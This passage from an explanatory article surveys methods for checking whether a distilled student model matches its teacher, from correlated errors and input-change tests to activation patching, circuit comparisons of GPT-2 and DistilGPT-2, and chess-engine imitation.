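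Even shared wrong answers need a baseline, because models that never learned from each other make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested 71 models on questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random choices would match 33% of the time. Among 349 models on a second set of questions, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. The rates were higher for more accurate models and for models from the same company. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

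Suppose a student repeats 70% of its teacher's wrong answers, and an unrelated model of similar size and accuracy repeats 60%. The student closes (0.70 − 0.60)/0.40 = 0.25 of the gap between the unrelated model's rate and 100%, so the evidence of imitation is much weaker than it looks from the 70% alone.

These measures require an answer key, but a tester can find some shared mistakes without one. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, gave pairs of models a claim and its opposite, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so two models that do this share an error. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, this check found between 30% and 78% of the errors the models shared in their written answers. It misses cases where both models accept the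 false claim and reject the true one.

All of these tests become unreliable when the teacher makes few mistakes. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval for error consistency was still about 0.2 wide with 400 trials. A low score also doesn't necessarily mean that the student performs poorly. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak, statistically insignificant correlation between a language model's agreement with its teacher and its performance.

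### Changing the input

The tester often has to change the input to tell a shortcut from the teacher's rule. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), which introduced the CheckList method for testing language software, describes two kinds of test that do this. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the output, such as replacing one place name with another when judging whether a text is positive. A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the output in a known way.

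Neither test needs an answer key, and in distillation the tester doesn't have to decide how a model should react. The tester gives both models the altered input and compares how their outputs change. If the teacher ignores the place name and the student doesn't, they follow different rules, even if they agreed on the original text. Wu and colleagues applied this idea using datasets in which they had planted the cues themselves.

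In *The Imitator Game*, Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2026) used such a test on robots that watch a video of a person doing a task and then do it in their own surroundings. The robots had learned the tasks from a planning program in simulation. Because the objects in front of a robot often reveal the task, it could ignore the video and still succeed. The researchers therefore replaced the video with one of a similar but different task and left everything else unchanged. One of the four policies tested, π0.5, received a written description of the video instead of the video.

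| Policy | Success with the right video | Success with a video of a similar task |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | 81% | 31% |
| XSkill | 79% | 31% |
| π0.5 | 73% | 15% |
| Diffusion Policy | 67% | 3% |

With a video of an unrelated task, ACT still succeeded 30% of the time, while Diffusion Policy never did. All four policies depended on the video, but three sometimes succeeded without the right one. The test doesn't show that the policies understood the video. ACT succeeded only 2% of the time on tasks absent from its training data, so it may have used the video mainly to choose among tasks it had been trained on. A mismatched video could also disrupt a policy simply because the input is unfamiliar.

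A more demanding test is to request a different task that the robot could do in the same scene. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, tested robot policies that follow written instructions. Without any instruction, π0.5 still succeeded in 51.7% of attempts, compared with 96.9% with instructions, and OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 69.1%, compared with 97.1%. When π0.5 received a new, feasible instruction in a familiar scene, it did the new task in 13.2% of attempts and the old one in 60.9%. Removing the familiar object from one set of scenes doubled the average success of three policies on the new tasks, from 20% to 40%, so part of the problem was that object rather than a lack of skill.

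A good result in one scene may not carry over to another. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) tested a policy that did the instructed task in 97% of trials when only the instruction identified it. In scenes where the layout had always identified the task during training, the policy did the instructed task in 0% of trials when the instruction named a different task from the one the layout indicated. One policy trained on both kinds of scene gave almost the same results, 98% and 0%.

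Such robots still make some use of language. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) reports that replacing the instruction with a random sentence lowered the success of all four policies it tested, by amounts that varied with the task. *InstructMove* (2026) found that π0.5 could use an instruction to find a new target, but often grasped something even when the instruction named no valid target. Testers should therefore record what the model did after the change as well as whether it failed. They also have to guess which changes matter, so a student can pass every test while relying on a cue they never varied.

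### Comparing scores on different texts

A student language model's own output is another changed input, so the tester should measure its divergence from the teacher both on text the teacher wrote and on text the student wrote. If the student matches the teacher on the teacher's text but not on its own, its errors probably build up as it writes. If it matches only on its own text, it may be writing text on which the two models easily agree.

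*Teaching a Moving Student* (2026) separates these effects during training. Let $E(i,j)$ be the average divergence between student $i$ and the teacher on text that student $j$ wrote. The total change during training then splits into two parts:

$$E(\text{new},\text{new})-E(\text{old},\text{old})=\underbrace{E(\text{new},\text{old})-E(\text{old},\text{old})}_{\text{same text}}+\underbrace{E(\text{new},\text{new})-E(\text{new},\text{old})}_{\text{same student}}.$$

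Suppose the divergence on the student's own text falls from 0.50 to 0.05, but the new student's divergence on the old student's text is still 0.40. Only 0.10 of the fall comes from better imitation on the same text, and the other 0.35 comes from the change in what the student writes.

*Teaching a Moving Student* applied this method to a small Qwen3 student and found some remaining disagreement on the student's original text. More training on that text reduced the disagreement further. About 99% of the original prefixes had become less likely under the trained student, so its own rollouts would rarely reveal the disagreement, but a user's prompt might. In other runs, much of the improvement is real. *Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that the loss on one fixed set of prefixes fell from 0.789 to 0.057.

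A low divergence also has to be read together with entropy, because forward KL can be small even when the cross-entropy and the teacher's entropy are both very large. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) describes a student whose forward KL was low while both quantities approached 12 nats. A uniform distribution over about 163,000 tokens has that entropy, so the two models matched mainly in that both spread probability almost evenly across tokens.

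| Low divergence on the student's text, with | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Entropy near zero, repeated lines, responses at the length limit | A loop |
| Entropy near its maximum, incoherent text | Neither model can predict the next token |
| Normal entropy, very short responses | The student stops before the difficult part |
| Entropy, repetition and length like the teacher's | Possibly a real match |

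None of these measurements can replace the others. In a control experiment in *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation* (2026), flattening the teacher's probabilities raised the student's entropy from 0.43 to 0.66 after one update, but the length of its reasoning did not change measurably. Repetition has to be measured separately, for example by the share of tokens in repeated lines, which peaked at 23.8% in another of the paper's runs. Before training, a developer can also rank the student's responses by the teacher's advantage, as Cui and colleagues did, to see whether responses that loop rank highest.

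Average entropy can hide a loss of variety at positions where several continuations are reasonable. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) found that 18.5% of a teacher's tokens had an entropy of at least 1, but only 6.8% of its student's did. Because the teacher's saved text doesn't change during training, a change in the student's entropy on that text must come from its predictions, not from differences in the text it writes. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) found that forward KL raised a student's entropy on such text and reverse KL lowered it.

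Comparing single tokens can also miss differences between whole answers. Cui and Pei (2026) found in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* that training on one teacher response per prompt makes a student's answers vary less from sample to sample, while students trained separately still differ from one another. A tester should therefore sample several answers to each prompt from both models, and should train more than one student if the goal is to judge the distillation method.

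### Searching for disagreements

A student that passes all these tests may still differ from its teacher on an untested prompt. For any finite list of tested numbers, someone can write a formula that gives the expected result on all of them and a different result elsewhere, like the one that returned 1 to 5 and then 126. Qwen3's vocabulary allows about $6\times10^{51}$ prompts of just ten tokens, so no one can try them all.

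Random tests can put an upper bound on how often the models disagree. If the models agree on all of $N$ randomly chosen inputs, the tester can be 95% confident that their rate of disagreement on inputs of that kind is below about $3/N$, because $(1-3/N)^N$ is about 0.05. With 3,000 inputs, the bound is 0.1%. But if the models disagree on one input in a million, 3,000 random tests have only a 0.3% chance of finding a case. The bound also doesn't apply to other kinds of input.

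For small networks, a proof can sometimes replace testing. *CEG4N* (2022) calls two networks top-1 equivalent if

$$\arg\max f(x)=\arg\max t(x)\quad\text{for all }x\in\mathcal I,$$

where $\mathcal I$ is the whole set of allowed inputs and not just a sample. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) proved that finding a violation is NP-complete for networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. In practical terms, anyone can quickly check a proposed disagreement by running both networks, but no known method finds one quickly in every case.

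A targeted search looks for disagreements between student and teacher without trying to rule them all out. The tester starts with an ordinary input, makes several small edits, keeps the one that most increases the divergence, and repeats from there. *CEG4N* similarly uses counterexamples to refine a quantised network, which stores its weights with fewer digits, so that it stays equivalent to the original.

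How much this helps depends on whether the divergence rises as the search gets closer to an input that triggers the difference. Suppose a student lacks its teacher's hidden rule of refusing any request that contains "tq". If the teacher becomes slightly more likely to refuse when one letter is right, the search can find the letters one at a time, in at most 52 attempts in total. If only the complete string has any effect, the search does no better than trying the 676 two-letter strings at random.

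One clear disagreement proves that the models are not equivalent, but it doesn't show how often they disagree in ordinary use. The tester should ignore near ties, since a very good copy of a teacher that gives two tokens 51% and 49% may rank them the other way. A search that finds no disagreement is harder to interpret, because the search may be weak. To measure its strength, the tester can train a copy of the teacher with a known hidden difference and check whether the same search finds it.

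## Testing the match by looking inside the models

If a student differs from its teacher only on rare inputs, a search over inputs can easily miss the difference. Someone with both models' weights can instead compare the models' internal computations, which may differ even where the answers agree.

Each layer of a transformer gives every token a new vector of numbers, called activations. A layer contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector separately. A circuit is a set of heads and MLPs that together carry out an identifiable computation, such as finding the right name from earlier in a sentence.

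### Similarity, probes and patching

Comparing two models' activations number by number is meaningless, because the vectors may have different lengths and hold the same information in different positions. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares relations between inputs instead. Let $X$ hold the student's activations, with one row per input, and let $Y$ hold the teacher's, after subtracting the average of each column. The matrices $K=XX^\top$ and $L=YY^\top$ then record how similar each model makes every pair of inputs, and

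$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}}.$$

The CKA score is 0 if the two patterns of similarity are unrelated and 1 if they are the same apart from scale. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025), in *Circuit Distillation*, chose CKA because rotating or rescaling a model's vectors doesn't change the score, so it works for models of different sizes.

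A high CKA applies only to the inputs used to compute it. Suppose one layer of the teacher stores an animal's shape as $+1$ for a cow and $-1$ for a camel, and one layer of the student stores the background as $+1$ for grass and $-1$ for sand. Because each layer stores one number per input, CKA is the squared correlation between the two. If every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, CKA is 1 even though the layers store different things. It drops to 0 if half the cows stand on sand and half the camels on grass.

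A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a chosen fact from a model's activations. If it succeeds on new inputs, the activations contain that fact in an easily readable form. Because the probe might do much of the computation needed to find the fact, researchers also train one on a network with random weights and compare the two probes' accuracy. Even a large difference doesn't show that the model uses the fact, since a network's activations can encode the grass without it affecting the output.

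Activation patching directly tests whether a model uses the information in its activations. A standard task for it is indirect object identification, in which the model should continue "Mary and John sat down to eat, and John passed the salt to" with "Mary".

1. The tester runs the model on this sentence and records all activations.
2. The tester runs it on a corrupted version, for example with the last "John" changed to "Mary", so that the right answer becomes "John".
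3. The tester repeats the corrupted run but replaces one head's output with the recorded output from the original sentence.
4. The tester measures how far the answer moves back towards "Mary".

The usual measure is the logit difference, $\log(p_{\text{Mary}}/p_{\text{John}})$. If it is 3 on the original sentence, −3 on the corrupted one and 0 after the replacement, that head restored half of the gap between the two runs. Testers can also patch in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the original, to see whether the model depends on the component. Ablation is a related test in which they replace a component's output with an average or with zero.

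Patching and ablation show that a component affects the output on the tested prompts. They can miss a component that has a backup, because removing either one alone changes little. To compare a student with its teacher, the tester also has to decide which components of the two models correspond.

### A student with half the layers

The smallest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 12 layers and 124 million parameters. Its student, DistilGPT-2, has 6 layers and 82 million. The student's developers started with a copy of about every other layer of the teacher, then trained the student on text and on the teacher's probabilities.

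In *Distilled Circuits*, Haskins and Adams (2025) compared how the two models continue a number sequence hidden in short sentences, such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2." They found each model's circuit by removing components one at a time and keeping those whose removal lowered the logit difference by at least 20%. Then they matched heads with similar attention patterns and checked the heads' roles with probes and patching. The table shows how much the logit difference changed when they removed each head.

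| Role of the head | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Detects the numbers | −33% | −88% |
| Moves them to the last token | −42% | −73% |
| Computes the next number | −35% | −78% |
| Detects repeated items | −28% | No such head |

One of the student's MLPs seemed to perform the functions of two MLPs in the teacher. The student also had no counterpart to a teacher MLP that pushed the answer towards repeating the last number. Removing that MLP made the teacher slightly better, so its absence probably did the student no harm.

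Haskins and Adams conclude that the student is less robust because it depends more on single components. The percentages overstate this dependence because the student's logit difference was smaller to begin with (3.75 against 6.12). Removing the head that moves the numbers reduced the logit difference by nearly the same amount in both models, about 2.7 in the student and 2.5 in the teacher. The other two matched heads did matter more to the student in absolute terms.

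The same pattern appeared in two other pairs, BERT with DistilBERT and Llama-3.1-8B with a 4-billion-parameter student. On average, removing a component lowered the logit difference by a percentage 2.6 to 4 times as large in the students as in the teachers. Each student had half as many layers as its teacher, so spreading the same work evenly over fewer components would by itself have doubled the average. The experiment measured robustness to internal damage, which may not predict how a model handles unusual inputs.

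### A single score for internal alignment

Comparing circuits by hand takes too long for large models, so Haskins and Adams proposed an automatic score. It first gives every component an influence between 0 and 1, which is the harm from removing it divided by the harm from removing the model's most important component. It then pairs each teacher component with the student component whose activations are most similar, and averages over the $n$ pairs:

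$$A=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i\,\big(1-|u_i-v_i|\big),$$

where $s_i$ is the similarity of the activations in pair $i$, and $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the influences of its teacher and student components. The score fell as the researchers added noise to the student's activations, so it does respond to damage.

But the score can be high even when the student can't do the task. GPT-2 and its student DistilGPT-2 scored 0.92 on indirect object identification, although GPT-2's average logit difference was 3.26 and DistilGPT-2's was −0.29, so the student tended to prefer the wrong name. GPT-2 and DistilBERT scored 0.77 on the number task, although they aren't teacher and student.

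This is probably because the formula counts every pair equally, even though most components have almost no influence on any one task. Suppose 98 of 100 pairs have a similarity of 0.95 and no influence in either model, while the two components that perform the task in the teacher are paired with student components that have no influence. The score is still 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.93. Dividing by the largest influence also hides whether a model does the task well or badly. Haskins and Adams recommend the score for choosing among students that perform about equally well, which avoids part of this problem. Weighting each pair by the teacher component's influence would reduce the rest.

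### One ability lost and another kept

In *What Survives Distillation?*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) studied the same two models on two tasks. On indirect object identification, accuracy fell from 94.8% for the teacher to 35.2% for the student. Guessing between the two names would give 50%, so the student was systematically wrong. The wrong name appears twice in these sentences and the right one once, so the student may tend to choose the repeated name, though it can't always do so, because it would then score 0%. Faumi and Sumanathilaka didn't test this explanation.

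In the other task, the model must complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number greater than 32. The student did so 87.3% of the time and the teacher 94.0%. One of the teacher's important attention heads for this task is head 1 in layer 9, counting from 0. The student has a head in layer 4 with a very similar attention pattern (average correlation 0.945).

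Faumi and Sumanathilaka say the student actively moved the teacher's mechanism to an earlier layer, but copying seems a simpler explanation. The student's matching head is also number 1 in its layer. Haskins and Adams matched the same pair of heads for computing the next number, and their other two matches on that task also have equal head numbers: head 4 in layers 4 and 2, and head 11 in layers 7 and 3. With 12 heads per layer, three such matches would be unlikely by chance but expected if the student started with copies of those layers. Distillation may have preserved these heads without needing to rebuild them.

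Training a student from random starting weights would test this. If the student developed a similar head for comparing years, the teacher's outputs alone would be enough to produce one.

The copying explanation also complicates the account of the lost ability. Faumi and Sumanathilaka propose that a circuit survives if its essential steps fit into the student's depth. Of the 26 heads they list for the teacher's name circuit, 19 are in layers 6 to 11, which the student doesn't have. But two of the heads that copy the right name to the end of the sentence are in layer 9, as is the head for years that survived. If the student began with a copy of that layer, it also began with those two name heads and later lost their function. The two heads depend on several earlier ones, so the loss may have come from missing steps earlier in the circuit.

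The two studies disagree on what remains of these name-copying heads. Haskins and Adams found a loose match in the student, with a similar attention pattern but much weaker attention to the right name. Faumi and Sumanathilaka found no head that favoured the right name as the teacher's heads do. Both studies found that the student fails the task, so they disagree mostly about what counts as a match.

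Their patching of the student's name circuit is weak evidence, because it tested the heads with the same layer and head numbers as the teacher's. Their CKA scores suggest that layers with the same number don't correspond. Layer 5 of the student and layer 5 of the teacher scored 0.31, while layers at the same relative depth averaged at least 0.79, even late in the network. A student layer can therefore resemble the teacher's quite closely even when the student lacks the teacher's ability to choose the right name.

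DistilGPT-2 also imitates its teacher poorly by today's standards. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, is about 50% higher than the teacher's on both collections of text in the study. The comparison therefore can't show how much two models' internals differ when their outputs match closely. A thousand ordinary test sentences were also enough to show that the student chose the wrong name, without anyone looking inside it.

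### Training the student to match components

Wu and colleagues' contrastive loss, described earlier, compares the features in the layer before the output. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace went further and trained students to match individual heads in a known circuit. Their loss is

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\sum_{c}\big(1-\mathrm{CKA}_c\big),$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the usual loss on the teacher's answers, the sum runs over pairs of matched heads, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second part. To choose the pairs, they removed heads one at a time from both models and matched each student head to the teacher head whose removal left a similar shortfall in accuracy, measured from the student's own starting accuracy.

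The teacher was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and the students had 1 and 3 billion parameters. One task was to track which object is in which box. The other was to say what a character in a story believes after someone moves an object while the character is away. The table gives the larger student's accuracy.

| Training | Objects in boxes | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 58% |
| Answers only, all weights | 78% | 63% |
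| Answers only, circuit heads | 77% | 62% |
| Answers and randomly paired heads | 63% | 49% |
| Answers and whole layers | 79% | 63% |
| Answers and matched heads | 82% | 65% |
| Teacher | 85% | 76% |

Matching the right heads helped, while matching random ones made the student perform worse than with no training. Matching the right heads beat matching whole layers by only two or three points.

Wadhwa and colleagues examined the smaller student on new box problems to test whether it had taken over the teacher's mechanism, which better answers alone don't prove. CKA between matched heads had risen from 0.37 to 0.71, compared with 0.41 after training on answers alone. This is weak evidence by itself, because the student was trained to raise that score. The attention of three important heads is better evidence. They gave 56% of it to the correct object, up from 37% before training and compared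 with 44% after training on answers alone. The rank correlation between the heads' causal importance in student and teacher rose from 0.18 to 0.55, but only to 0.27 after training on answers alone.

This is evidence that the mechanism partly transferred. But two heads can matter equally and still do different things, so the method can pair the wrong heads. The approach also requires access to the teacher's weights, an already known circuit, and a student that can do the task to some degree. For general next-token prediction, the relevant circuit might be most of the model.

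### Detecting a shared algorithm

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) tried to determine whether two models follow the same algorithm without first working out which algorithm either one follows. They start from the idea that many different networks can carry out one algorithm. If two models share an algorithm, the networks that carry out the first model's algorithm should be the same ones that carry out the second's.

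To produce such networks, they alter parts of a model that lie outside its circuit for the task and so shouldn't affect how it does the task. Each round then makes two comparisons. One asks whether a variant of model A has representations closer to another variant of A than to a variant of B, and the other does the same starting from B. If $s$ is the number of times in $n$ rounds that the variant of the same model is closer, the score, called congruity, is

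$$1-\left|\frac{s}{n}-1\right|.$$

Ten rounds give 20 comparisons. If variants of the same model are always closer, $s$ is 20 and congruity is 0, so the two models are easy to tell apart. If they are closer only 10 times, as expected by chance, congruity is 1.

Sun and Toneva checked the method on a task with known answers, deciding whether a list contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six procedures for it, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so their answers hardly distinguished them. Congruity was high between networks with the same procedure, averaged 0.43 among the sorting procedures, and averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting procedures.

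Earlier researchers had found that GPT-2 models use one circuit for indirect object identification and Pythia models use another. Average congruity was 0.13 between the two families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. A few pairs of models from different families scored higher than expected, for reasons that remain unclear.

The method still needs a circuit for each model to show which parts are safe to alter. Sun and Toneva also didn't apply it to a teacher and its student. DistilGPT-2 and its teacher would be a natural case on the task with years, where both models succeed and the dispute is whether they do so in the same way.

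### Imitating a chess engine

For most language models, nobody knows the full computation that a student would have to reproduce, but for chess engines it is known. Stockfish, one of the strongest, searches through possible sequences of moves and evaluates the positions they lead to. A network that produces its answer in a single pass can't carry out this search step by step.

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used Stockfish 16 to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in positions from 10 million human games, which produced 15 billion examples. They trained transformers with up to 270 million parameters to predict these estimates, then had each model play the move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

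| Player | Puzzles solved | Elo rating in a tournament of engines |
|---|---|---|
| 9-million-parameter network | 88.9% | 2025 |
| 270-million-parameter network | 95.4% | 2299 |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per move (teacher) | 99.8% | 2711 |

Hardly any of the puzzle positions were in the training data, so the network hadn't memorised them. Its puzzle score was close to its teacher's, but it was still a much weaker player. It was rated 412 points lower, so by the usual Elo formula it should score about 9% against the teacher.

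The largest network reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) avoids that label because online ratings are much higher than ratings from games on a physical board, and because nobody has tested such networks at slow time controls.

Some of the failures come from the training data. The target for every forced checkmate is a 100% chance of winning, whether the mate takes three moves or five, so the network can switch from one winning plan to another without finishing either, and it sometimes draws or loses a won game. Even a network that predicted every target perfectly would have this flaw. Ruoss and colleagues worked around it by letting Stockfish choose among the top moves when all of them were clearly winning, so the reported strength includes a little help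 from the teacher. The network also receives only the current position, so it can't detect when a repeated position is about to cause a draw. A chess master who reviewed its games also found occasional tactical mistakes.

### Look-ahead without an external search

Strong play alone doesn't show whether such a network has learned anything like search. Ruoss and colleagues didn't examine this, but Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) did in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, using a network from another engine, Leela Chess Zero. Leela's search tries out continuations and visits promising moves more often. The network learned to predict the results of searches by an earlier version of the engine, so it was also trained to imitate a search.

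Jenner and colleagues chose about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one didn't. To look for signs of planning, they examined the third move of each solution, the player's next move after the opponent's reply. The network has a separate vector for each of the 64 squares, so they could patch one square at a time.

Patching the square where the third move would land reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the squares with no obvious role averaged 0.55. One attention head often carried information from the landing square of the third move to that of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting one number in this head to zero reduced the log-odds by over 1.5. A probe also identified the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random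 weights.

The probe shows that the network represents a future move, and the patching shows that this representation affects its choice. Together they are good evidence of look-ahead in these puzzles, but they don't show that the network compares several lines of play, as a search does, or that it looks ahead in ordinary positions. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later identified more attention heads involved in look-ahead, and *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found signs that Leela's network evaluates moves in parallel. Showing strong equivalence with a search program would still require much more evidence.

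Having the right computation doesn't guarantee the right output, either. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines which move the same network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, the correct move ranked first at a middle layer but not in the final output. Patching and probes gave similar results on these "forgotten" puzzles and on solved ones, so look-ahead still seemed to work. The late layers favoured safer moves, but most of the solutions required a sacrifice.

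To test whether this preference was the cause, Sandmann and colleagues shifted the activations in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with this change solved 519 that it had missed before and missed 129 that it had solved before. They also ran the search that would have produced the training targets for the forgotten puzzles, which put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the correct move. The network therefore failed to match its teacher in these positions, even though part of its computation had found the teacher's answer. Caution is sensible in most games, but the network seems to have applied it in positions where it was wrong.

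Miłosz and colleagues argue that imitating a search has two further problems. The visit counts guide a search and only roughly indicate the best move for a player that can't search. The training positions also come from games played with search, while the network alone reaches different ones, as the drifting car did. When they trained a newer Leela network further by having it play against itself without search, its puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and its playing strength stayed the same or improved slightly. Training only on puzzles produced the largest puzzle gain of any version in the study, but the network lost about 260 Elo points, so a puzzle score is no safer as a training target than an agreement score.

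### When different internals do no harm

One might object that how a student reaches its answers makes no difference if it agrees with its teacher everywhere that matters. Many internal differences are harmless. GPT-2 and Pythia use different circuits to identify the indirect object, and both get it right. DistilGPT-2 lost a component that had made its teacher slightly worse. Treating every difference as a fault would rule out most students that are smaller than their teachers.

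Faumi and Sumanathilaka reply that the circuits they studied are well established and that losing one caused systematic errors in the student. But those errors are a difference in behaviour, so the example doesn't answer someone who cares only about behaviour. A stronger answer would be to take a student that passes broad behavioural tests, find an internal difference from its teacher, and use that difference to predict an input on which the student fails. Neither study of DistilGPT-2 did this.

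The objection is right if the student agrees with its teacher on every input that matters. In practice, people infer that agreement from a sample of inputs, and knowing how the student works can strengthen or weaken the inference. If the student relies on a picture's background to identify cows, a tester can expect trouble with cows on sand before testing any. Good results on grass are a better reason to trust the student elsewhere if it relies on the animal's shape.

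Internals can also matter when behaviour agrees completely, because people modify and study models as well as query them. The bilingual student described earlier matched a teacher that knew no Korean, yet a little further training restored its Korean. A developer who plans to fine-tune a student, or to shrink it by removing components, needs to know more than its current outputs. So does anyone who wants to apply an explanation of a teacher's circuits to its student.

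Behavioural tests are still necessary when two models have similar internals. DistilGPT-2 had a high alignment score on a task it failed, and Leela's network could find a winning move and then play another. Internal comparisons are most useful for deciding which inputs to test next. For DistilGPT-2, a tester could write some sentences in which both names appear equally often and others in which the right name appears more often. If the student's errors disappeared in the first set and it did better still in the second, the repeated-name rule would be a good explanation. If the errors remained, the tester would have to keep looking inside the model for another cause.
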